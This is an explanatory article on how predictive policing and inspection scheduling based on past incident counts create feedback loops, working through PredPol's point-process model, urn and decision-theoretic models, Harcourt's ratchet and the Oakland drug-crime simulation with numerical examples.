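# Feedback loops from past incident counts in predictive policing and the allocation of public services

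## How past incident counts decide where patrols and inspectors go

Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can decide where to send officers. It grew out of hot spots policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and commanders send extra patrols to the places with the most. City agencies similarly use old complaints and violations to plan the rounds of housing or food inspectors. All of these methods rely mainly on the number of incidents previously recorded in each place.

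Past incident counts are a sensible starting point for deciding where to send staff, because staff are scarce and crime clusters in small areas. But the counts depend partly on where staff have already been. An officer who spends the evening on one street will record incidents that go unrecorded on the next. If the force uses those records to decide where to send officers the next day, it creates a feedback loop in which a forecast changes where staff go, which changes what they record, which changes the next forecast.

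### From record to patrol and back

Leicestershire Police ran a simple version of the cycle in 2024–25. According to Nottingham Trent University's *What was the impact of hot spot policing on street violence*, the force picked places with high levels of street violence or anti-social behaviour in the previous 12 months, then sent foot patrols to 25 small areas at set times. The 12-month figure is a lagged count, the number of incidents recorded in a place during an earlier period and used as an input to a forecast. The force used this count more or less directly as its forecast, assuming that last year's worst places would also be this year's.

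Each of those 25 areas is a hot spot. The College of Policing's *Hot spots policing* (2022), guidance for forces in England and Wales, defines a hot spot as a small area where crime occurs often enough to be predictable. It adds that an officer standing in the middle should be able to see most of the area. In forecasting software, a hot spot is usually a grid cell with a high count or predicted rate.

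The cycle can also repeat daily. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how this worked in Los Angeles with the method behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting product. Whenever someone entered a burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle in the police database, software copied the date, time, type and address to a server. At 4 a.m. a program used the last 365 days of these records to score every 150-by-150-metre box in each police division. The 20 highest-scoring boxes went onto a map. Officers received printed copies at roll call and were told to "get in the box" when they had free time. The next morning's run included any new reports.

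British policy is moving the same way. In April 2026 the Home Office announced that it would share mapping technology with 27 police forces to identify knife crime hot spots as small as 0.1 square kilometres, which are due to get more patrols and cameras (Police Professional, *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots*, 2026).

What goes into the database is never everything that happened. Underlying incidents are all the incidents in a place, whether or not anyone recorded them. They enter the records by two routes, and Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the routes the names that most later work uses. A reported incident is on file because a victim or resident told the authorities. A discovered incident is on file because an officer or inspector was there to find it. So for any area and any week:

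recorded count = reported incidents + discovered incidents

Only discovered incidents depend directly on where patrols and inspectors go, so the mix of discovered and reported incidents in the data matters. A burglary victim has good reason to call the police, and most burglary records begin with such a call. Neither the buyer nor the seller in a drug sale has that reason, so records of drug crime come largely from officers who were looking for it. Reports from the public also miss some incidents, and they can miss more in one neighbourhood than in another.

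### Turning counts into a forecast

The simplest forecast is a moving average. The analyst divides the city into cells and averages each cell's incident count over the last few periods. A cell with 6, 2 and 4 burglaries in the last three months gets a forecast of 4 for the next. *What are we measuring?*, a set of slides by Davies, Birks and Smith from a British government programme on concentrated crime, lists the choices an analyst has to make: the size and shape of the areas, how far back to look, and how often to redraw the map. The patrol scheme they model looks back six months and updates every month.

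Some methods weight or smooth the incident counts. According to Mohler and colleagues, researchers in a Philadelphia foot patrol experiment ranked places on three years of crime, weighting the years 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 from most recent to oldest. Kernel density estimation, a common way to draw hot spot maps, replaces each incident with a small smooth bump spread over the surrounding streets and adds up the bumps. The length of the lookback window affects the feedback loop, because a shorter window drops old distortions sooner but gives more weight to whatever last week's patrols discovered.

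A regression or a neural network uses many past counts at once. The inputs for a cell might be its burglaries in each of the last two months, the totals in neighbouring cells, and the number of emergency calls about fights or gunshots. Calls are included because demand is wider than recorded crime. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026) defines it as events that require police action, and notes that non-crime incidents take up a large share of police resources. A regression finds the weights on these inputs that would best have predicted past records, and a neural network does the same with a more flexible formula. Pittsburgh's police later tried models of this kind in the field. A promotional overview of HunchLab, a commercial system, describes a forecast that combines baseline crime levels and recent nearby events with the distance to mapped features, the location of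 known offenders, and past police presence taken from vehicle GPS.

An analyst would need that last input, a record of where officers were, to tell more crime apart from more patrolling. But a model given this record won't necessarily use it that way, because these models are fitted to *recorded* incidents. If a patrol reliably produces extra records, a model that predicts extra records where patrols go is accurate when judged against those records.

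The best-known forecasting model, used in PredPol, is a self-exciting point process, in which each recorded event temporarily raises the predicted rate of events nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues adapted it from seismology to residential burglary in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), reasoning that burglars return to houses and streets they already know, so one burglary makes another nearby more likely. The model therefore separates background events, which arise independently, from triggered events, which follow from earlier ones.

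For the Los Angeles trial, Mohler and colleagues simplified this to a formula for each box $n$ on the grid:

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega\,(t - t_n^i)}$$

$\lambda_n(t)$ is the predicted rate of events in box $n$ at time $t$, say burglaries per day. The background rate, $\mu_n$, is constant over time and represents whatever makes the box a chronic problem. The sum covers every earlier event in the same box, and $t_n^i$ is the time of the $i$-th event. Each event adds $\theta\omega$ to the rate when it happens, and this addition then fades exponentially, faster when $\omega$ is larger. Over all future time, these additions total $\theta$ per event, so $\theta$ is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers.

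With invented values of $\theta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$ per day, a burglary this morning raises the box's rate by 0.02 burglaries a day. Half of that increase is gone after a week, and in total, every five burglaries add one expected burglary.

The background rate comes from past records, not from facts about the place such as its shops, its bus stops or the income of its residents. The trial estimated long-term hot spots "from the events themselves", so a box with many records over the past 365 days gets a large $\mu_n$. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each event is to be background or triggered, given the current parameters, and recalculating the parameters from those probabilities. Both terms are counts of old records, but the background term averages them over a year, while the triggering term gives each record a weight that shrinks daily.

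The formula uses only recorded events and has no term for where officers were. Ensign and colleagues say that PredPol therefore predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered, rather than where crime will happen. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that the crimes they forecast are under-reported and that the model leaves out the effect of police intervention.

### Turning a forecast into a deployment

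Agencies use an allocation rule to turn forecasts into deployments. Two such rules are common. Under the top-ranked rule, extra patrols go only to the cells with the highest forecasts, as with the 20 boxes in Los Angeles. In Foothill, one of the three divisions in that trial, the boxes covered 0.38% of the land. Officers still answered calls outside the boxes, but the forecast gave them no other reason to go there.

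Under the proportional rule, an area with 30% of the predicted incidents gets 30% of the patrols. A force with only one patrol can follow this rule by choosing the area at random, with each area's probability equal to its predicted share. Real schemes often mix the two approaches. Davies and colleagues compare several options for England and Wales, including a national ranking on count alone, an equal number of cells for every force, and a division in proportion to each force's crime problem, which they describe as the Home Office's current method.

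The choice of rule looks like an administrative detail, but it can decide whether a small error in the records matters.

### Two areas with the same amount of crime

Suppose that areas A and B each have 100 underlying incidents a week, and that residents report 40 of them in each. A 40% reporting rate is plausible, since Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, arrive at the same average for Baltimore by applying national reporting rates to the city's mix of crimes. Last week, the police happened to record 45 incidents in A and 40 in B. They have one spare patrol and send it to A because its count is higher.

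The patrol goes to A and discovers 10 incidents that residents had not reported. A's count is now 50, and B's is 40, so the patrol returns to A the next week. It discovers another 10, and the counts are again 50 and 40. This continues for as long as the force keeps the rule. Anyone who consults the database will conclude that A has 25% more crime than B and that the forecast has been right every week.

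If the starting figures had been reversed, five records would have made B the permanent hot spot. The force can't learn this from its own data because it can't see the 60 unreported incidents in B. This is censored feedback, meaning that the authority sees only the incidents its own deployment could reach. One week with the patrol in B would produce 50 records there and 40 in A, reversing the apparent difference. Exploration means sending some resources to places the forecast does not favour in order to learn what is there.

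If only the allocation rule changes, so that the patrol divides its time in proportion to the counts, A gets 53% of the time in the first week and B gets 47%. The patrol then discovers about 5.3 incidents in A and 4.7 in B, which makes the new counts 45.3 and 44.7. The next week's split is almost exactly even, because most of each count comes from residents' reports, which are equal in A and B.

The example also assumes that the patrol prevents no incidents, whereas the College of Policing bases hot spots policing on deterrence, the fall in underlying incidents that police presence causes. Deterrence weakens the loop because it leaves residents of the patrolled area with fewer incidents to report. Under the top-ranked rule, if the patrol prevents 30 of A's 100 incidents, residents report 28 and the patrol still discovers 10. A's count of 38 is then below B's 40, so the patrol moves. If the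 patrol prevents only 15, A's count is 34 plus 10, or 44, and the patrol stays. It then remains in the safer area week after week, because its discoveries add more to A's count than deterrence removes. With these numbers, the two areas' counts are equal when the patrol prevents 25 incidents a week.

### Inherited, preserved and amplified skew

Forecasts based on biased records can go wrong through three different faults, and a system can have one without the others. People often call all three "feedback loops."

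Inherited skew is an error in the starting record, like the 45 against 40. It may come from chance, differences in reporting, or years of uneven policing. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, the legal scholar Rashida Richardson traces one such history in the United States, in which segregation concentrated social problems in poorer, non-White neighbourhoods, police presence there rose in response, and the resulting stops and arrests became the crime data. Inherited skew misleads the first forecast even without a feedback loop. If it comes from a lasting difference in how readily residents call the police, it will mislead every later forecast without a loop too, because the same residents continue to call less often.

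From the second week on, the two areas show preserved skew, meaning that the gap between them neither grows nor closes. The original 45 and 40 have dropped out of last week's count, and without a patrol both areas would have settled at 40. A stays ahead only because of the patrol's 10 discoveries there. The proportional rule also preserves the skew if residents report nothing. A force that starts with 53% of its records in A spends 53% of its patrol time there and makes 53% of its discoveries there, so on average A's share stays at 53%.

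Amplified skew is a gap that the loop enlarges. The move from 45 against 40 to 50 against 40 was a single step of this kind, after which the one patrol had nothing more to add. For the growth to continue, a larger gap has to bring more patrols. Suppose the force has ten patrols, five in each area, and each discovers 2 incidents a week. Every week the commander moves one patrol to whichever area had the higher count. Starting again from 45 and 40, with 100 underlying incidents in each area throughout:

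| Week | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Recorded in A | Recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 56 | 44 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 58 | 42 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The previous week's incident counts appear to justify each reallocation of patrols. This is runaway feedback, in which the allocation moves further and further from the true distribution of incidents. In this example, it stops only because B has no patrols left to reallocate.

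Running totals can make a constant skew look like a growing one. In the one-patrol example, adding ten weeks of records to the starting figures gives 545 incidents for A and 440 for B. The difference has grown from 5 to 105 and will keep rising, even though the deployment has not changed since the first week. To show that a feedback loop is amplifying the skew, an analyst has to show that the allocation is changing from week to week.

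### When people want the visit

Most of the debate about predictive policing concerns places that get too many officers. Allocating officers by past incident counts also leaves other places with too few, though residents there may well want more patrols. Where people want a service, getting too little of it is a greater harm than getting too much.

The problem is easier to see with inspections, since a tenant with a broken boiler generally wants an inspector. Suppose two districts have 100 unheated flats each. Tenants file 40 complaints in the first district and 20 in the second, perhaps because those in the second fear the landlord or don't know whom to call. The city's only inspector goes to the first district and finds 10 more unheated flats, so the recorded counts are now 50 and 20. Repairs, like deterrence, will lower the first district's count in time, but the inspector will keep going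 there until it falls below 20. Cities that plan their work from complaint lines face this problem.

Police records also omit problems that residents don't report. The criminologist Charlotte Gill pointed out at the National Academies workshop that these can include issues residents are particularly worried about. A forecast built on those records will give an area with unreported problems a low score, and officers will have no reason to go and check.

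## What mathematical models show about when the loop runs away

The two-area example showed that a feedback loop can sustain a false estimate of crime, but its numbers were invented, so it can't show how large the error would be in a real police force. Several researchers have modeled the loop mathematically and solved for its long-run outcome. The share of patrols misplaced in their results ranges from a few percent to nearly all, mostly because the models differ in how much of the data comes from residents, how the force turns counts into patrols, and whether patrols prevent any crime.

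### A patrol drawn from an urn

Ensign and colleagues modelled the loop with a Pólya urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every morning the force's only officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. The officer adds another ball of that colour only after discovering an incident there.

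The proportional rule for a force with one patrol is meant to give each area the same percentage of patrols as it has of the crime.

Ensign and colleagues start by assuming that residents report nothing and that an officer who visits an area discovers incidents at that area's true crime rate. The second assumption favors the police because it rules out bias in what officers notice or record once they arrive.

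If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. This value follows a Beta$(n_r, n_b)$ distribution, which covers shares from 0 to 1, where $n_r$ and $n_b$ are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Its mean is the starting share of red balls, and it gets narrower as the starting number of balls rises.

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so two identical cities could end up sending 10% and 80% of their patrols to area A. With 45 red balls and 40 black, the long-run share of red balls averages 53% and is usually between 48% and 58%. The paper also uses starting counts of 609 and 379, the numbers of incidents recorded in two regions of Oakland, California. With those counts, the share averages 62% and is rarely more than three points from that. So a police force with many old records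 will keep dividing its patrols in roughly the same proportions as those records, even if the areas have equal crime.

Here the loop preserves the existing skew, with some random variation. A chance run of early discoveries can push the share either way, and later discoveries are too small a part of the total to push it back. More data collected this way won't correct the share, but an officer who chose the area by tossing a fair coin each day would soon learn that the areas are the same.

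### A small difference in crime rates

If a visit to area A turns up an incident 10% of the time and a visit to area B 11% of the time, B has 52.4% of the crime and should get 52.4% of the patrols. In the urn model, however, B's share of patrols approaches 100%, whatever the starting counts.

The drift comes from counting B's small advantage twice. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls of each color, the next ball added is black with probability 0.11/0.21, or 52.4%, which is correct. But once black balls make up 52.4% of the urn, B also gets more of the visits, and the next ball is black with probability 54.8%. Until B's share of the records reaches 100%, its share of new records is larger than its share of old ones.

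That theorem describes the long-run limit, which the process can take a very long time to approach because each new ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills up. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour holds more than 14,000 by the time B's share reaches 60%. If the officer makes one visit a day and roughly one in ten leads to a discovery, that takes more than 360 years.

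Runaway feedback happens much sooner if a force ignores old records. Suppose a force with many patrols divides them each month in proportion to the previous month's discoveries alone. The ratio of B's patrols to A's then grows by a tenth every month, and B has about 90% of the patrols after 23 months. The lookback window therefore largely determines whether runaway feedback happens fast enough to matter in practice. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate a forecast that relies on recent records. Over 1,000 days, nearly all the patrols went to the area with more crime.

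A force that only wanted to discover as many incidents as possible would send everyone to B, since it would make 11 discoveries per 100 visits there instead of 10. Doing so is a mistake if patrols are supposed to match the distribution of crime, or if anyone later uses the records to compare the areas.

If the urn model sent out several patrols a day, luck would average out and the split would stay closer to the starting records, but patrols would still drift towards the area with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues expect the same problems with more than two areas. The assumption about discovery is a more serious simplification, because the urn responds to how often a visit produces a record. If crime is easier to see in A than in B, perhaps because more of it happens outdoors, A can end up with all the patrols even if it has less crime than B.

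### Adding residents' reports

Most forecasts use incidents that residents report as well as those that police discover. In the urn model, residents of both areas add balls every day, wherever the officer is. The officer still adds balls only for the area visited.

Let $w_r$ be the weight on reported incidents and $w_d$ the weight on discovered ones, with the two adding up to 1. Let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the true crime rates, and assume for now that both kinds of record follow them. If A gets a share $x$ of the patrols, the split is stable when A also produces a share $x$ of the new records:

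$$x = \frac{w_r\lambda_A + w_d\lambda_A x}{w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B) + w_d\left(\lambda_A x + \lambda_B(1-x)\right)}$$

The numerator is the new records from A, and the denominator is all new records.

Ensign and colleagues took their rates from an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, which estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in one region and 2.82 in another. The first region's true share is 3.69 out of 6.51, or 56.7%. With equal weights on reported and discovered incidents, the equation becomes

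$$0.87x^2 + 5.64x - 3.69 = 0$$

and its solution between 0 and 1 is 0.599. The first region gets 59.9% of the patrols, when it should get 56.7%. With discovered incidents alone it would get 100%. Out of every hundred patrols, the loop misplaces about three in the mixed case and 43 in the other.

Other weights, put into the same equation, give these long-run splits:

| Weight on residents' reports | Patrols sent to the first region |
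|---|---|
| 100% | 56.7% |
| 75% | 57.8% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 25% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 0% | 100% |

The error stays small until discovered incidents make up most of the data, and then it grows quickly. Ensign and colleagues say that reports can weaken the runaway feedback without removing it, and the table is consistent with this. But an approximate formula in their paper overestimates the error. It gives 65.4% for the equal-weights case because it omits a term about as large as the correction it keeps.

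Reports also reduce the influence of the starting counts. The paper pairs the first region, which had 609 recorded incidents, with a randomly chosen region that had only 7, although their estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. An urn that started with the recorded counts would at first send 99% of patrols to the first region. With equal weights, that share ends at 65.9%, compared with the region's true 61.0% share of incidents.

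All of these results depend on residents reporting crime at the same rate everywhere. The numbers come from drug offences, which residents rarely report, so the lower rows of the table are more realistic. If reporting rates differ between areas, the loop neither corrects nor worsens the resulting skew in patrols. When A and B have equal crime and equal discovery rates, A's share of patrols settles at its share of the reports. If residents file 40 reports in A and 20 in B, A gets two-thirds of the patrols indefinitely. Ensign and colleagues accept that real reporting is uneven, and say that their results are less certain without the assumption of equal reporting rates.

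People assessing these systems now distinguish between reported and discovered incidents. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives a knife crime model at West Midlands Police as one example of hot spot prediction. It lists feedback loops among the risks of such systems, especially for offences that officers discover through stop and search.

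### Sending every patrol to the top-ranked area

Because the officer draws from the urn at random, B gets some visits as long as it has any balls, and the force keeps learning about it. This crude form of exploration is why the urn always ends up favouring the area with the higher discovery rate. Sending the officer only to the top-ranked area removes this safeguard.

Suppose area A has 100 incidents a week and area B has 110, and residents report 40% in each. The reports alone, 40 in A and 44 in B, would rank the areas correctly. But if one unusual week puts the patrol in A, and it discovers 10 more incidents there each week, A's count is 50 and the patrol never leaves. B would need more than 50 reports a week to attract the patrol, which means more than 125 incidents. B could therefore have up to a quarter more crime than A and still never get the patrol.

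In this example, reports limit the mistake, because if B had 200 incidents, its 80 reports would move the patrol there at once. There is no such limit for an offence that nobody reports. A's count is 10 and B's is zero, however many incidents B has. In a city with thousands of cells, the rule causes most of its errors among cells near the cut-off, which have similar amounts of reported crime. The cells with the most reported crime would make the list with or without the loop.

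Better statistics don't fully solve this. *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) models a police chief who never misreads the data. The chief divides patrols between area A, which switches at random between a high-crime state and a safe one, and area B, which has a known, steady crime rate. The chief starts with a probability $p$ that A is in its high-crime state. If a patrol catches an offence in A, $p$ jumps to 1, because offences happen there only in the high-crime state. Each patrol that finds nothing there lowers $p$. When nobody is patrolling A, the absence of recorded offences gives no information about its state, and $p$ drifts back to its long-run average.

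A "greedy" chief patrols A whenever the harm expected there today exceeds the loss from taking officers away from B. If $c$ is that loss and $\lambda x$ is the crime rate in the high-crime state, the chief patrols A whenever $p$, the probability of that state, is above $c/(\lambda x)$. With a loss of 0.3 and a crime rate of 1, the cut-off is 30%. A far-sighted chief sets a lower cut-off, because a patrol in A also produces information that will improve later decisions.

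If A's crime rate is very low or very high, both chiefs end up doing the same thing. In between, the greedy chief patrols A too little and therefore over-polices B, the traditionally high-crime area, even though the forecast is unbiased and the chief reads it correctly. In this model A never settles into one state for good, so the chief can't explore for a year and then stop.

Che and colleagues also proved that, in the long run, the greedy chief does no better than a chief who ignores the data and relies on A's average crime rate. The data would help if they sometimes showed that A was safe enough to leave alone, but the chief can learn that only by patrolling it. The greedy chief cuts patrols as $p$ falls towards the cut-off, and so never becomes confident enough of A's safety to benefit from the data. If A's long-run average is below the cut-off, patrols there eventually stop, as they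 would without data.

Residents' reports break this trap because they can show that A is quiet when no officer is there. With reports, the greedy chief does better than the one who ignores the data, but this advantage disappears as reporting falls to zero. The urn model leads to the same conclusion about the value of residents' reports, though the two models have little else in common.

### Correcting for patrols, but not enough

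Most police forces probably fall between the urn model, which makes no correction for where officers were sent, and Che and colleagues' model, in which the chief corrects for it perfectly. Hübert and Little (2023), in *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing*, modelled these intermediate cases with a number, $\nu$, that measures how far a commander overlooks the fact that more policing produces more records, a mistake they call selection neglect.

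In the model, recorded crime in a group equals its true crime rate times the share of police time it receives. A commander with $\nu = 0$ divides the recorded count by that share and recovers the true rate. A commander with $\nu = 1$ treats the recorded count as the true rate. The groups can be neighbourhoods. In the paper's main example, an unprejudiced commander with correct beliefs allocates police time in proportion to crime.

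If the first area's crime rate is $r$ times the second's, the commander in that example ends up giving it the share

$$\frac{r - \nu}{(1-\nu)(1+r)}$$

With the Oakland rates, $r$ is 1.31, and a commander who makes no mistake gives the first region 56.7% of police time. That share rises to 61% at $\nu = 0.25$, 70% at 0.5, and 97% at 0.75, unless some rule sets a lower maximum. A moderate correction is therefore enough to avoid most of the problem, though a token one avoids very little of it.

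With equal crime rates and no prejudice, any correction, however small, brings the split back to half and half. The split stays where it started only when $\nu = 1$, as in the urn model.

In this model, prejudice has the same effect as a difference in crime rates. If a commander dislikes one group and polices it more, the commander then concludes from the extra records that the group commits more crime. Hübert and Little show that the error can also spread, because officers learn from records that their colleagues created. They conclude that giving officers trustworthy outside information on crime rates should reduce the disparity.

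Hübert and Little also mention an effect that works the other way. A tenth patrol on the same street may find much less than the first did. A commander who doesn't realise this will see few discoveries per patrol and *underestimate* crime in the heavily policed area. Hübert and Little don't think this overturns their result, but they leave the size of the effect to future research.

### Patrols that prevent crime

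So far, nothing the police do in these models changes how much crime there is. Deterrence can reverse the loop, as the two-area example suggested when the patrol moved on after preventing 30 incidents. A general formula shows when that happens. If $p$ is now the level of patrol in an area, the expected number of recorded incidents is

$$N(p)\,[\,r + (1-r)\,q(p)\,]$$

Here $N(p)$ is the number of underlying incidents at patrol level $p$, $r$ is the share that residents report, and $q(p)$ is the chance that the patrol finds an incident nobody reported. More patrol lowers $N$ and raises $q$, so the count can rise or fall.

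In an invented example, a new patrol cuts underlying incidents from 100 to 90 and raises $q$ from 0 to 0.2. If residents report half of all incidents, the recorded count rises from 50 to 54. Crime has fallen by 10%, but recorded incidents have risen by 8%, so police who follow a forecast based on the records will return to the area. If residents report 90% of incidents, the count falls from 90 to 82.8, and the forecast for the area will be lower.

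More generally, if the patrol prevents a fraction $\delta$ of incidents and $q$ starts at zero, the count rises when

$$q\,\frac{1-r}{r} > \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

In the example, the break-even reporting rate is 64%, so a patrol raises the count if a smaller share of crimes is reported. Che and colleagues cite figures for the United States in 2020 in which police heard about less than 32% of property crimes. For burglary, however, the example's 20% chance of discovery is far too high, since a passing officer can rarely tell that a house was burgled if the owner hasn't called. With a 2% chance, the break-even rate drops to about 15%, and a patrol that prevents a tenth of burglaries would lower the count. For drug possession, where $r$ is close to zero, almost any discovery will raise the count.

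The formula therefore predicts that the feedback loop will differ between offences, even with the same software and officers. The deterrent effect also has empirical support. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) found that patrols directed by a predictive algorithm in a large US jurisdiction reduced serious property crime.

Deterrence also changes the outcome of the urn model. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if patrolling B full time cuts its rate below 10%, a visit to A becomes more likely to produce a record than a visit to B, and A's share of the balls starts to rise. The patrols then settle at a split where a visit to either area is equally likely to produce a record.

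Even when patrols lower the count, the feedback loop can allocate officers badly. An area where patrols work well will lose them because its count falls, and will get them back only after crime returns.

### Harcourt's ratchet

Legal scholars argued about the same mechanism in connection with racial profiling long before predictive policing software existed. In *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, Harcourt (2003) worked through an example in which police use last year's jail admissions to decide whom to stop. He wanted to show that this practice widens disparities even if its defenders are right about crime rates.

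Harcourt's example is a city of eight million, roughly the size of New York, where men aged 15 to 40 commit all the crime. A minority group makes up 25% of these men but 45% of prisoners. Harcourt assumes that this gap reflects real offending rates of 4.95% in the minority and 2.02% in the majority. Police make 150,000 stops a year. In the first year, 45% of the stops are of minority men, matching their share of prisoners. In each later year, the minority's share of stops matches its share of the previous year's new prison admissions. Harcourt also assumes that each extra person jailed means one fewer offender in that person's group.

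| Year | Minority share of stops | Minority share of new admissions | Minority offending rate at year's end | Majority offending rate at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 67% | 4.65% | 2.06% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% | 4.09% | 2.14% |
| 3 | 82% | 90% | 3.46% | 2.25% |
| 4 | 90% | 93% | 2.90% | 2.38% |
| 5 | 93% | 94% | 2.46% | 2.52% |

By the end of the fifth year the majority offends at the higher rate, and the minority still makes up 94% of new admissions. Harcourt calls this a ratchet. In all five years, the police jail more people than the 4,125 a year Harcourt calculates for stops spread evenly across the population, so anyone judging by arrests would think the policy was working.

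The ratchet repeats the urn model's second result, with groups of people in place of areas. It moves faster because the police use only last year's admissions and because one group starts with well over twice the other's offending rate. It isn't quite permanent, but the correction starts several years late. If the same calculation runs for a sixth year, the minority's share falls from 94.2% to 94.1%, because a stop in the majority group is now slightly more productive than one in the minority.

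The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the police never divide arrests by stops. If they did, they would see in the first year that the minority's rate was about two and a half times the majority's, and they would have no reason to give the minority 82% of the stops two years later. This is the extreme form of what Hübert and Little call selection neglect. The second is that people don't change their behaviour when the police stop them more or less often. Harcourt says he is assuming that crime responds very little to policing. He accepts that members of the targeted group might offend less and everyone else more, which would narrow the gap, but he considers this a more remote effect because it requires offenders to know about the policy and respond rationally.

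Harcourt grants this premise for the sake of argument, but he also doubts it. In New York between January 1998 and March 1999, police made 9.5 stops of African Americans for every arrest, compared with 7.9 stops of European Americans. If the police had simply been following differences in offending, stops of African Americans should have led to arrests more often than stops of European Americans.

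### Offenders who respond to the police

Economists who model profiling usually make the opposite assumption, that potential offenders weigh the gain from crime against the risk of getting caught. If police then concentrate on the group where searches succeed most often, members of that group have more reason to stop offending and everyone else has less. The success rates converge until the police gain nothing by shifting further, so the loop settles when offenders respond this strongly.

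A system that sends patrols where they catch more offenders may still settle on a bad policy, because catching more offenders is a different goal from reducing crime. Suppose area A has 200 offences and area B has 100. Each patrol added to A prevents 2 offences there, and each patrol removed from B leads to 5 more there. Moving ten patrols from B to A changes the totals to 180 and 150. More officers are now where there is more crime to find, but total offences have risen from 300 to 330.

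Harcourt developed this argument in a later book, *Against Prediction* (2007). In a review from the same year, *Harcourt contra divinationem*, Shalizi explains that the outcome depends on each group's size and elasticity, meaning how strongly crime in the group responds to policing. If the profiled group has few legal ways to earn money, extra policing may change its behaviour very little, while a larger group that the police now ignore may respond a lot.

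*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) reports a related result for the decision to convict. In its model, people choose whether to commit a crime, and a judge sees noisy evidence about each of them. A judge who wanted to be right as often as possible would convict members of a high-crime group on weaker evidence, because the group's record is informative. But that rule leads to more crime, because people can't change their group's record by behaving well, so using it weakens the link between what they do and whether they are convicted. To minimise crime, the judge should require equally strong evidence against everyone. The result was much the same when the model included police who choose how intensively to inspect each group and want as many successful inspections as possible.

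Che and colleagues also model offenders who respond to policing, committing crimes when they expect enforcement to fall below some threshold. The greedy chief again does no better than one without data. The far-sighted chief gets a lower crime rate, because offenders know that this chief can learn from patrolling even where crime looks unlikely. This advantage lasts only while the police know more than the offenders. If offenders have the same records and can make the same forecasts, all three policies lead to the same result.

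Which of these models fits a given city depends on how strongly people there respond to patrols, which researchers have had trouble measuring. Shalizi wrote in 2007 that nobody had any idea what this elasticity was. *Against Prediction* concedes that the police search data then available measured neither the elasticity nor how often members of different groups actually offend.

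## What simulations on real crime records show

The models in the previous section mostly describe two areas with fixed crime rates, but simulations can cover a whole city. The researcher runs a forecasting program on a map and a set of crime records, one day at a time, and sends imaginary patrols to the places where it predicts crime. The program adds the crimes these patrols are assumed to find to the records, then makes the next day's forecast. The researcher has to choose how much a patrol finds, because no crime database contains that figure, and much of the result depends on this choice.

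### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known simulation is in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which was also the source of the Oakland crime rates in the urn calculations. Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with the true distribution of crime. No city has a complete list of its crimes, so they chose drug use, which health researchers measure independently through the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a survey of a representative sample of Americans. They applied its 2011 results to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics, and estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid.

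By this estimate, drug users lived all over the city, with more where the population was larger. But in police records for 2010, drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations. These areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. The extra patrols would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in these groups. Low-income households would also have received a disproportionate share of the patrols.

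This run contains no feedback loop because the forecasts did not affect the records. The disparity comes from a skew already in the police data, which the algorithm copied.

Lum and Isaac added a feedback loop in a second run. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they increased the crimes observed there that day by 20% and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. Compared with the run without extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in flagged squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Lum and Isaac reasoned that officers under pressure to be productive might find more crime the longer they stayed in a place. They did not measure the size of this effect, but assumed 20% to show what would follow.

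In this simulation, nearly all of the disparity in the records existed before the loop began. The 20% increase applies to each day's real records, so it can raise the count in a constantly flagged square by at most a fifth, which would turn a 200-to-1 difference into 240 to 1.

### Objections to the Oakland study

The news site The Markup (2021) points out that the study used no predictions PredPol had made for a police force. A more common objection is that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In the Los Angeles trial, it forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

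Lum answered this objection in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, which the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research organisation, published a month after the article. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on the police data. She wrote that their argument applies to any model that uses police records without correcting for how the police collected them, and that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from the Oakland data.

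This is a good defence of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the effect would be as large for other offences. Most burglary records come from victims' calls, so a burglary forecast would depend less on past patrol patterns and more on any differences in how readily victims call the police.

Lum also corrected the article's use of the word "arrests." The incidents came from a database of crime reports, which includes drug incidents that didn't lead to an arrest. She said this data is very similar to what PredPol uses.

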